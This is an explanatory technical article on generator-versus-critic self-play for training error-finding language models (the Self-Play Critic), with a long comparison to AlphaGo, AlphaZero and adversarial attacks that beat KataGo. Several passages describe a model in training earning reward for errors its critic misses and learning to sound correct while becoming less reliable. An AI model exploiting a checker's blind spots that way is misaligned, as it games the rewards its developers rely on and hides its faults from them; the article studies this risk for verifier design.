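# Adversarial self-play between a generator and a critic, and the risk that the critic learns only its generator's errors

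## The generator, the critic and the concern about overfitting

Adversarial self-play between a generator and a critic trains language models to find errors. The generator produces the work under review, and here it writes errors on purpose. The critic judges whether a step, an answer or a program is wrong, and it may explain why. A critic that gives only a score is usually called a verifier. Both begin as copies of one model. The generator earns reward when an error gets past the critic, and the critic earns reward when it catches one. Self-play is the general term for training a model against copies or earlier versions of itself, and the AlphaGo line of Go programs made it famous.

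The main uncertainty about the method is whether the critic learns to find errors in general or only the kinds of error that its generator writes.

### What critics are for

Companies train chat assistants partly by having people rate answers, then making the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. This breaks down when people cannot tell good answers from bad ones, as is often the case with code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI asked contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code from ChatGPT in which other contractors had hidden bugs. The reviewers typically spent around fifty minutes on an answer, but caught substantially fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT, a model the team had trained to write critiques. They also caught fewer than ordinary ChatGPT did when prompted for a critique.

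Volume adds to the difficulty. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites figures from Meta, where over one year the lines of code per change rose by 106% and the number of changes per developer per month by 51%. Much of the checking has already passed to machines. An automated reviewer at OpenAI was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day by October 2025, according to Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that Kerner (2026) describes in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code that those same agents wrote. (A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.)

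A critic has to learn from examples of right and wrong work, and somebody has to label them. In mathematics, the most informative labels attach to single steps. A process reward model is a verifier trained on such labels to estimate, given a problem and the solution so far, the probability that the latest step is correct. These labels are expensive because, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes, experts must annotate every step. PRM800K, a widely used collection, contains human labels for 800,000 steps. Labelling whole solutions by their final answers costs much less, but bad reasoning sometimes reaches a right answer and is then labelled correct.

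Labels also become outdated. Experts who mark up one model's output are recording that model's mistakes, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPC* that the next model may make different ones. The same thing can happen within a single training run. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes how a model in training gradually moves away from the responses that its reward model learned from, which makes the scores less trustworthy and easier to exploit. In both cases, the error distribution changes, meaning which errors a source produces, in which contexts, and how often. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) object to static datasets because the errors in them stay fixed while the errors that matter get subtler.

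### One round of the contest

Take a small problem. A shop sells notebooks at $4 each and takes 25% off the whole bill when a customer buys more than ten. What do twelve notebooks cost? A correct solution has three steps:

1. Twelve notebooks at $4 come to $48.
2. Twelve is more than ten, so the discount is 25% of $48, which is $12.
3. The price is $48 − $12 = $36.

The rules that follow are those of the Self-Play Critic, or SPC, the system that Chen and colleagues built for mathematics.

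The generator receives the problem, step 1 and the correct step 2, and rewrites step 2. It might write, "The discount applies to the notebooks beyond ten, so it is 25% of $8, which is $2." The arithmetic is correct, but the interpretation of the problem is wrong. A sneaky generator earns reward only when an error like this is real and the critic misses it.

A validity check then decides whether the supposed error is real. A separate model, the solver, finishes the solution several times from the original step 2 and several times from the rewritten one. The rewrite counts as an error if most attempts from the original reach $36 and none from the rewrite do. If the generator had only rephrased the step ("a quarter of $48 is $12"), the solver would still have reached $36 and the rewrite would not have counted as an error.

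The critic then receives the problem, step 1 and the rewritten step 2, with no indication of where step 2 came from. It writes a short analysis followed by a verdict. Its training also includes untouched correct steps, so it cannot win by calling every step wrong. The rewards are as follows.

| What the generator or solver supplied | Critic's verdict | Generator's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
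| A rewrite that is not a real error | None; the critic never sees it | −1 | None |
| A real error | Wrong | −1 | +1 |
| A real error | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| An untouched correct step | Correct | None | +1 |
| An untouched correct step | Wrong | None | −1 |

Other versions of the game use different rewards. Juneja and colleagues give their generator 0 when the critic catches a real error and −1 when the generator fails to write one, so an obvious error scores better than none.

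Reinforcement learning uses these rewards to improve how the models play. A model's policy assigns a probability to every possible output for each input. Training raises the probability of outputs that earned more reward than average and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose the critic writes four critiques of the notebook step, and only one mentions that the discount covers the whole bill. That critique earns +1 and the others −1, so the update makes the critic a little more likely to recheck the terms of a discount. The generator learns the same way from its own wins and losses, and the updated models can then play again.

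The word "critic" has an older and different use in reinforcement learning. In actor-critic methods, an actor network chooses actions and a critic network predicts how much reward will follow from the present position. That prediction helps training separate good actions from lucky ones, but it doesn't show whether a step is wrong. On a very hard problem, a flawless first step may still leave little chance of success, and a wrong step can lead to a right answer if a later mistake cancels it. Even specialists confuse the two ideas. Gadetsky and colleagues observe that some researchers define process reward models as predictors of eventual success, while they use the term for models that judge whether a step is correct. The critic in the contest also judges correctness. The validity check does use the solver's eventual success, but only as evidence about whether the step is wrong.

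### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a critic does. Recall is the share of real errors it catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that point to real errors. If a critic judges 100 wrong steps and 100 correct ones, and raises 80 alarms of which 60 fall on wrong steps, its recall is 60% and its precision is 75%. Researchers sometimes also report recall on correct steps, which is the share of correct steps the critic accepts. In this example it is 80%.

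Assessing a critic requires both the share of wrong steps it flags and the share of correct steps it accepts, because either number alone can mislead. Chen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, as a critic of long mathematical solutions. It flagged 95% of the wrong steps but accepted only 3.3% of the correct ones. The test contained equal numbers of each, so about half of the steps it flagged were correct, roughly the same proportion as if it had flagged steps at random.

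The right balance between recall and false alarms depends on the use. Trębacz and colleagues gave up some recall in the reviewer that OpenAI's engineers work with, because people stop using a tool that keeps raising false alarms. For checks during training, they accept more false alarms to catch more mistakes.

### Why researchers want the contest

The game generates its own training data. Once the validity check runs automatically, nobody has to label the new steps, and only the computing budget limits the supply of wrong ones. People may still have labelled the examples used to train the two models initially. A new solver's solutions can go straight into the game.

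The data should also get harder as the critic improves. The generator stops being rewarded for errors that the critic reliably catches, so training pushes it towards errors that still get through. Juneja and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about a die whose faces are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. After a first roll, the odd faces double if the roll was odd and the even faces halve if it was even, and the question is how likely a 2 is on the second roll. After 500 training steps, their generator was miscounting the odd faces. After 1,000, it was doubling every face instead of only the odd ones. By 3,000, it worked out both cases correctly, with chances of 2/6 and 1/6, but then took their plain average, 1/4. The cases are not equally likely (an odd first roll has probability 1/3), and the correct answer is 2/9. A reader might well miss this error because every calculation in the last version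 is correct. This is a single example that the researchers picked, but it shows the progression that the method is meant to produce.

However, the difficulty has to suit the learner. *SWE-growth* (2026), which applies the same idea to models that repair software, describes a case in which training the bug-writing model led it to produce a bug that the learner fixed on some attempts but not others. Reinforcement learning can learn from such a bug by comparing the successes with the failures, which it can't do if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds.

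Another hope is that self-play will produce more realistic errors. An inserted error is one that a person, script or model puts into correct work on purpose. A natural error is one that a person or model makes while trying to be right. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT largely on bugs that contractors had inserted, and named the difference between those bugs and language models' natural errors as a key limitation. They suggested that a model trained to insert subtle bugs might produce more natural ones. A sneaky generator is such a model, but its reward depends on whether the critic misses the error, not on whether the error resembles a natural one.

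### The concern

During self-play, every error the critic sees comes from the generator. In use, the errors come from other sources, such as a solver that misread the question, a programmer in a hurry, or a model that did not exist when the critic was trained. The critic's rewards measure only its recall on the generator's errors, so beating the generator does not show that the critic will catch these other errors. A critic that catches its own generator's errors much better than errors from other sources has overfitted to the generator.

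The notebook problem shows how this could happen. Suppose misread discounts get past the critic more often than any other error the generator tries. The generator is rewarded for them, so it writes more of them, and the critic learns to reread the terms of every discount. Then a solver writes that twelve notebooks at $4 each cost $46. If the generator never makes multiplication errors, the critic has had no practice catching them, yet its record against the generator looks just as good as if it had.

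The validity check does not prevent this, because it establishes only that a step is wrong, not that anyone would make the mistake. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) make the same point about software in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*. Running a program's tests can confirm that a bug is real, but few of the many edits that break a test look like bugs that occur in practice. They trained one model both to plant bugs and to fix them, and found that it got better at repairing synthetic bugs but worse at repairing bugs that people had written. Their model fixes code rather than criticising it, so the result suggests that critics could have a similar problem but does not prove it.

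Recall can vary with the source of the errors even without adversarial self-play, so reports of recall need to specify that source. Trębacz and colleagues found that their reviewer recovered a consistently larger share of known issues in code written by people than in code written by Codex, OpenAI's coding model. The test covered only issues that people had already identified, so it doesn't show how well the reviewer finds issues that everyone missed.

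Ordinary overfitting is a different fault, in which a model learns accidents of a finite training set and does worse on fresh examples from the same source. A held-out sample exposes the problem, and more data of the same kind fixes it. A critic that has overfitted to its generator could catch every error in a held-out sample from that generator, so only errors from another source can reveal what it misses. Training it on a million more errors from the same generator would still teach it nothing about the $46 error if none of them was a multiplication mistake.

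How much harm the gap does depends on how developers use the critic. If the critic only reviews work, people or tests may later catch the errors it misses. The danger is greater when developers use its score as the reward for training another model, because that model can earn reward for errors the critic misses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar warning about process reward models. If they reward steps that merely look plausible, the model in training may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

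The gap should stay small if the critic wins its rounds by redoing the work, for example by multiplying 12 by 4 itself and rereading the terms of the discount, because this would catch a wrong step whoever wrote it. But the critic might also win by learning what its generator's errors tend to look like. The contest score doesn't show which method the critic used, and a real critic probably uses some of both.

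The failures that Juneja and colleagues report suggest that the critic's practice matters. Their critic accepted two solutions that used a theorem whose conditions did not hold. One applied the Alternating Series Test, a rule for series whose terms switch sign each time, to a series whose terms do not. The other used Jensen's inequality without checking that the function was concave over the whole range in question. The researchers guess that their generator had trouble writing errors of this kind, perhaps because the underlying model was too small.

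## Self-play in Go programs from AlphaGo to AlphaZero

DeepMind made self-play famous with AlphaGo (2016), AlphaGo Zero (2017) and AlphaZero (2017). The idea is much older. Arthur Samuel's checkers program was learning from its own games by the 1960s, and Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached master level at backgammon in the 1990s.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can try every continuation.

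### How the first AlphaGo learned and played

AlphaGo relies on two kinds of neural network. A policy network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each legal move. A value network takes in a position and puts out one number, a prediction of who will win. (The value network is a critic in the older, actor-critic sense.)

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a policy network to imitate strong human players by predicting their moves in about 30 million positions from an online Go server. The network predicted the right move 57% of the time on positions it had not seen before.

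They then copied this network and improved the copy through self-play. After each game, training raised the probability of the winner's moves and lowered the probability of the loser's. After a day of training, the copy beat the imitation network in more than 80% of games. The copy played about 30 million more games against itself, and the value network learned to predict the winners from single positions.

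In a real game, AlphaGo also looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations through many simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position and moves down the tree, favouring moves that have done well in earlier simulations and moves to which the policy network gives a high probability but which the search has seldom tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it with the value network and plays out the rest of the game with a small, fast policy. It then averages the two results and uses the average to update the record of every move on the path. After the simulations, AlphaGo plays the move they visited most often.

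The imitation network guided this search better than the self-play network, although it was the weaker player. Silver and colleagues suspect this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. A generator of errors that is rewarded for winning, and not for variety, could likewise settle on a narrow range of errors.

### Two precautions against overfitting

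During self-play, AlphaGo's policy network played against opponents chosen at random from a pool of its earlier versions. The team added a copy of the network to the pool every 500 rounds of training. Silver and colleagues explain that this stabilised training by preventing the network from overfitting to the current policy. A network that plays only its latest version can learn a trick that works against that one opponent and forget how to counter older styles of play. The equivalent in critic training would be to test the critic on errors from earlier generators as well as the current one.

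The value network overfitted when trained on complete human games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on test positions. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same winner, so the network could memorise how each game ended without learning to evaluate positions.

The team therefore built a new training set with only one position from each self-play game. The imitation network played each game up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one random legal move, and the self-play network finished the game for both sides. The position just after the random move went into the training set, labelled with the eventual winner. The errors were now 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing. The training error had risen, as expected when a network can no longer memorise its answers, and the gap between the two had almost disappeared.

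Drawing positions from separate games addresses ordinary overfitting. Only the pool of opponents guards against overfitting to an opponent, and its protection is limited because every opponent in it descends from the same network. The team did test the value network on human expert games, where it was consistently more accurate than quick playouts with the fast policy.

### AlphaGo Zero: learning from search

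AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the rules and a single network with random weights. The network takes a position s, including the recent moves, and outputs (p, v) = f(s). Here p lists a probability for every move, and v predicts the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

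Training repeats the following loop:

1. In each position, the program runs 1,600 simulations of tree search. At every branch, a simulation takes the move a with the highest Q(a) + U(a). Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U(a) is a bonus for exploration, equal to k × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)), where P(a) is the network's probability for the move, N(a) is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to all moves in that position, and k is a constant.
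2. The visit counts become a new list of move probabilities, π. A move with many visits gets a high probability.
3. The program draws its move from π and continues until the game ends. The rules then determine the winner, which gives a result z of +1 or −1 for each player.
4. The network trains on the stored positions so that its p comes closer to π and its v comes closer to z.

The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is

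l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in predicting the winner. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities and the network's, and it is smallest when the two match. The last term penalizes large network weights θ to help reduce ordinary overfitting, and c sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.7 and move B a probability of 0.3, and rates the position at v = 0.4. The search finds a strong reply to A, so only 20% of its visits go to A and 80% go to B. The player later loses, so z = −1. The value term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. The policy term is −(0.2 × ln 0.7 + 0.8 × ln 0.3), or about 1.03. Its minimum, about 0.50, would occur if the network gave A a probability of 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8. Training therefore shifts probability from A to B and lowers the network's estimate of the position.

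The search chooses better moves than the network alone because it examines their consequences. A move can look natural but lose a group of stones four turns later, and the damage is easier to recognise once it is on the board. Training then teaches the network to recommend immediately the moves that previously took 1,600 simulations to find, and the improved network makes the next search stronger. The fully trained network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without search, and 5,185 with search. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

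To vary the games, the team added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, and during the first 30 moves of a game the program often played moves other than the most visited one. But they dropped the pool of old opponents. The strongest version so far played both sides of every training game, and a new version replaced it only after winning more than 55% of a 400-game match. Silver and colleagues report that learning went smoothly, without the oscillation and forgetting they had expected from earlier research.

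DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted both the moves and the winners of professional games better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, yet AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first day of training. Predicting human play poorly doesn't matter for a Go program that wins, but the corresponding weakness would be serious in a critic.

### AlphaZero and the match results

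AlphaZero applies almost the same procedure to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) keeps the loss and allows z to be 0 for a draw. It removes the 55% test, so one network updates continually and always generates its own training games. It also stops using the Go board's symmetry to create extra training examples, since chess and shogi lack it. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one design could be both general and strong.

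AlphaGo Lee played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. AlphaGo Master used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm but started from human games, and it beat leading professionals 60–0 online.

| Program | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | AlphaGo Master | 89–11 |
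| AlphaZero | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days | 60–40 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses |
| AlphaZero (shogi) | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion programs that people had built by hand over many years. Neither took part in AlphaZero's training, so AlphaZero's wins against them showed that it had learned more than how to beat itself.

### The equilibrium argument for self-play

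Game theory gives a reason to expect this. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, each player has a strategy that guarantees at least a certain average result however the opponent plays. When both players use such strategies, they are in equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing strategy alone. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the guaranteed average is zero. A player with an equilibrium strategy will therefore at least break even on average against every opponent, including those it has never played.

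Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this ideal. It is the average result of the best counter-strategy, minus what the opponent would average against an equilibrium strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option a third of the time. Suppose someone plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the games and loses a fifth, for an average of 0.3. No other reply does better, so the exploitability is 0.3.

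The same game shows how self-play can go wrong. If every new version learns the best reply to the last one, rock leads to paper, paper to scissors, and scissors back to rock. Each version always beats the one before it, but the hundredth is as exploitable as the first because the game is non-transitive, meaning that scissors beat paper and paper beats rock, but scissors lose to rock.

Fictitious play, proposed by the mathematician George Brown in 1951, is an idealised form of self-play that avoids the problem. Each player chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past moves. In rock-paper-scissors, the players keep switching options, but over time the share of each option approaches a third. The averages approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. AlphaGo's use of a pool of earlier opponents is somewhat similar.

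Real programs meet the conditions of this theorem only loosely. Fictitious play needs an exact best reply in every round, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many to compute such a reply. A neural network instead learns an approximate reply from the positions its own games happen to reach. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero also played against their best or latest version rather than an average of all earlier ones.

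There were still grounds for optimism about Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) note that self-play should already have found and corrected any weakness that is easy to find. They also cite Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), who argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve. If so, cycles might occur among beginners, but a program that beats the best humans should also beat anyone an ordinary amateur can beat.

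### Testing the argument on KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by a method close to AlphaZero's. They trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary started from random weights and played against fixed copies of KataGo, moving to stronger versions as it improved. It learned only from its own side of the games, and during its search it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

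The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did this by getting KataGo to pass too early and then passing too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead on points. The team then added a rule that prevented KataGo from passing until it was safe, which stopped the attack completely, and trained a new adversary.

This adversary found a deeper weakness: it leads KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo without the passing rule, at 4,096 visits (simulations) per move, a search setting at which KataGo plays far above human strength. If the two sides played each colour equally often, KataGo's exploitability is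 at least 0.95, where the maximum is 1.

Most amateurs can beat the adversary, even though it beats a program that beats professionals. The amateurs, the adversary and the program form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, at a level of play where such cycles were supposed to be rare in Go.

Extra search helped KataGo but did not solve the problem. With ten million visits per move, which can take more than an hour even on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, an enormous advantage. Other players have since beaten several other leading programs with the same method.

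However, finding the weakness took a determined search. The adversary used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training, and KataGo had been in public use since 2019 without anyone known to have exploited the weakness. Self-play had made KataGo excellent against ordinary opponents but very weak against one that looked for its mistakes. For a critic, the ordinary opponents correspond to people and models that are trying to be right, while a model in training that earns reward whenever the critic approves its work is more like the adversary.

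### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo was winning nearly all its games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary used a slightly different version of the same attack to win 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

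Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) studied defences more broadly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had more than twice as much training on ring positions. They also ran their own arms race, training an adversary and a defender in turn for nine rounds. They built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the vulnerability came from the usual neural network design. They estimate that KataGo needs only about 64 visits per move to play above human level, so all the tests below used strong opponents.

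| Defence | Visits per move by the defender | Best win rate of a new adversary in the tests at that setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

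The 91% came from an attack in which the adversary arranges the board so that KataGo sacrifices two stones for a recapture that the rule against repeating a position forbids. The other attacks in the table all captured a ring, differing only in the ring's size and shape or in the stones inside it. People see little difference between these variants, but a defender that had learned to stop one often failed against the next.

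The arms race is the closest of these experiments to critic training, because attacker and defender kept adapting to each other. The defender's success against past adversaries was a poor guide to how it would do against new ones. With a moderate amount of search, the final defender beat all eight adversaries it had trained against, usually losing only a few percent of games. But the ninth adversary, the first it had not trained against, won 42% of games even when the defender used 65,536 visits per move. Another new adversary, which started from an early adversary and never met the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits per move, after using less than 5% of the defender's computing power.

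The training did help somewhat. The newcomer's win rate fell to 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits, and in general the repaired programs took more computing power to beat. Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks. The obstacle in their arms race was the computing power needed to find those attacks, since training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

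The vision transformer's failure suggests that the cause is not specific to one type of network. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely cause, because a program may explore little when its opponent is equally strong and evaluates the board the same way. They have not shown this directly, and a weakness of deep learning in general would also explain the results.

More recent work on other games has found similar results. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test that froze players trained by several methods and trained a new opponent against each. Training with a league or population of opponents generally produced less exploitable players than training against a single fixed opponent, but even these players eventually lost more than half their games to the new opponent. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes strong play from perfect play. It cites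 research by Zhou and Riis on games whose best moves follow an exact mathematical pattern, where AlphaZero-style programs can become champions without learning the pattern.

Two events in 2026 illustrate the difference between a Go program's strength and its exploitability. In July, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin won the second game with careful, conventional play, but he had a two-stone head start worth about 17 points and KataGo was limited to 20 seconds per move. A month later Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that people could now beat the top programs by playing messy, apparently foolish moves. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes him as saying that this works even when the program gets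 a nine-stone head start.

### How critic training differs from Go

The contest between generator and critic lacks several features that helped self-play succeed in Go.

A Go program can work out the winner from the final board and the rules, so z is always correct. The Self-Play Critic infers whether a step is wrong from a solver's attempts, so its labels can be noisy. AlphaGo Zero also learns from its search, which uses the rules to simulate what moves lead to. For every position, the search produces better move probabilities than the network's own, and the network is trained to match them. In the Self-Play Critic, a critique receives only a reward of +1 or −1, and no search produces a better critique for the critic to copy.

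Both sides in Go also play the same game, so one network can play black and white, and a good move that it finds for one side is available to the other. Its opponent in self-play is always about as strong as it is. A generator and a critic have different tasks, writing errors and finding them, so progress in one does not guarantee progress in the other, and one model may become much stronger. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) makes this contrast for a game in which a challenger sets software problems and a solver tries to fix them. With enough computing power and a large enough model, self-play in Go or chess can be expected to reach superhuman level, but a sufficiently capable challenger in the software game can find strategies that earn it high rewards while the solver learns nothing useful.

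Irving, Christiano and Amodei drew on the example of Go in their 2018 proposal, *AI safety via debate*. Two models argue for competing answers in front of a human judge, and both learn through self-play by trying to win. This is closer to Go than the contest between generator and critic, because both debaters have the same task. But the judge may choose the wrong winner, so debate also lacks Go's reliable scoring.

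The largest difference is in what the models face after training. A Go program's opponents will all play Go, and an equilibrium strategy would, on average, match or beat any of them. A critic could in principle have a similar guarantee, with a minimum level of success against errors from any source, if its generator could write every possible error and the two models reached an equilibrium. KataGo's record gives little reason to expect training to reach one. Real generators also produce a limited range of errors, as the theorem errors that Juneja and colleagues' critic missed may illustrate.

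Even a perfect equilibrium might not produce the most useful critic. Suppose a critic has time for one careful check per solution. Checking the arithmetic catches 90% of arithmetic slips and 30% of misread problems, while checking the reading catches 30% of arithmetic slips and 90% of misread problems. If the generator always makes the kind of error the critic is less likely to catch, the critic does best by picking one of the two checks at random with equal probability, which catches 60% of either kind.

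Now suppose the critic checks a solver whose errors are 90% arithmetic slips and 10% misread problems. The equilibrium critic still catches 60% of them. A critic that always checked the arithmetic would catch 84%. If training had stopped while the generator was producing only misreadings, and the critic had learned to check only the reading, it would catch 36%, even though it catches 90% of its own generator's errors.

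## How the Self-Play Critic is trained

The contest trains the Self-Play Critic (SPC) on inserted errors, but Chen and colleagues tested it on natural ones after each round. Their results give some evidence about how far practice against a generator carries over to other errors. The generator and the critic both start as copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba with seven billion parameters. They first learn by imitation from steps that people have labelled, then play two rounds of the contest.

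### Learning from human labels

The labels come from PRM800K, which OpenAI collected and described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). A model fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and people marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral. The team preferred to show them solutions that ended in a wrong answer but scored highly with its best verifier at the time. PRM800K therefore contains natural errors, but they all come from one model, and many are errors that a verifier had already missed.

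PRM800K often has both a correct and a wrong continuation of the same partial solution. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of this kind and asked it to explain how to turn the correct step into the wrong one. GPT-4 had to choose one of five types of error, plan the change, and write as if it had not seen the wrong step in advance. These are the five types, with examples from the prompt:

- **Logical errors**, such as counting cases wrongly or listing only some of a number's factors.
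- **Calculation errors**, such as a faulty simplification, factorization or substitution.
- **Misunderstood conditions**, such as using only part of a condition or misreading what the problem asks for.
- **Wrong rules, formulas or properties**, such as misapplying a property of complex numbers or misidentifying a prime.
- **Wrong approaches**, such as an incomplete solution.

About 13,000 of these explanations made up the generator's first training set. Fine-tuning minimises the average of −log π(y|x), where x is the problem, the solution so far and the correct step, y is GPT-4's explanation followed by the wrong step, and π(y|x) is the probability the model assigns to y. This teaches the generator to deliberately write the errors that another model had made by accident. Its prompt lists the same five error types throughout self-play, but its reward doesn't require it to use all five, or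 to use them as often as real solvers do.

To collect examples of good critiques for the critic, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, to judge a mix of correct and wrong steps from PRM800K. Its critiques were long and often ended without a clear verdict, so the researchers used GPT-4o to rewrite them as a short analysis followed by a conclusion. They kept only critiques whose verdict matched the human label. About 21,800 remained, 9,400 on correct steps and 12,400 on wrong ones. Fine-tuning on this set produced the round 0 critic.

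Chen and colleagues' claim in their abstract that the method works by "eliminating the need for manual step-level annotation" is true only of the later rounds. Human labels supplied the generator's first examples and filtered the critic's, and self-play builds on what both models learned from them.

The contest also needs problems with known final answers, because the validity check depends on them. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that most self-play with language models has been done in mathematics and code, where programs can check the results. The paper adapts self-play to detecting hallucinations (false or unsupported statements), which have no ready-made checker.

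### One step through a full round

The generator rewrites correct steps from three solvers: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Chen and colleagues used several solvers to vary the style of the steps, though the three models belong to only two families.

Each solver first attempts every problem four times, and the researchers discard the problems it never solves. About 90% of the training data comes from problems it solves once or twice, and the rest comes from easier ones. The solver attempts each of the harder problems 16 times, and the researchers pick one step from each solution that reaches the right answer.

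A solution can reach the right answer and still contain a wrong step. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked MATH solutions with correct final answers and found a mistake in 18.8% of them. Some of the supposedly correct steps in SPC's training data are therefore probably wrong, but the share should be lower than 18.8% because a solution with one mistake usually contains sound steps too.

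Chen and colleagues give an example in which the solver has to convert the binary number 1011001 to base 4. It splits the digits into pairs from the right, giving 1, 01, 10 and 01, and turns each group into one base-4 digit. Its third step joins these digits to make 1121, which is correct. The round then goes as follows:

1. The generator chooses a calculation error, plans a slip in joining the digits, and writes 11121.
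2. The rewrite passes the validity check, which requires at least 75% of the solver's attempts from the original step to succeed and none from the rewrite.
3. The critic writes that the digits should combine to give 1121, and concludes that the step is incorrect.
4. The critic earns +1 and the generator −1.

This error is fairly easy to catch, because a critic that joins the four digits itself will notice the extra digit. In decimal, the correct result is 89 and the wrong one is 345.

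SPC applies its reward to the critic's whole written critique, whereas in the game that Juneja and colleagues define, the critic only outputs 1 for a correct step or 0 for an incorrect one. Training in SPC can therefore strengthen the way the critic checks a step as well as its verdict. But because the reward depends only on the verdict, training can also strengthen a poor analysis that happens to reach the right one.

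### The training objective

SPC uses offline reinforcement learning. The models first play all the games of a round without changing, and training then works through the stored results. It moves the model's weights θ in this direction:

∇L(θ) = E[ (π_θ(y|x) / π_old(y|x)) × A(x, y) × ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ]

A(x, y) = R(x, y) − b − β KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is what a player received, y is what it wrote, and E is an average over the stored games. The factor ∇ log π_θ(y|x) is the direction that makes y more probable. The advantage A measures how much better y did than a typical output.

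The fraction is the importance ratio. It corrects for the difference between the old policy, π_old, which generated the stored outputs, and the policy in training, π_θ, which changes with every update. If π_θ is 1.5 times as likely as π_old to generate a certain critique, that critique counts 1.5 times as much. This weighting estimates the average that new games would give, so the models do not have to replay the round after every update.

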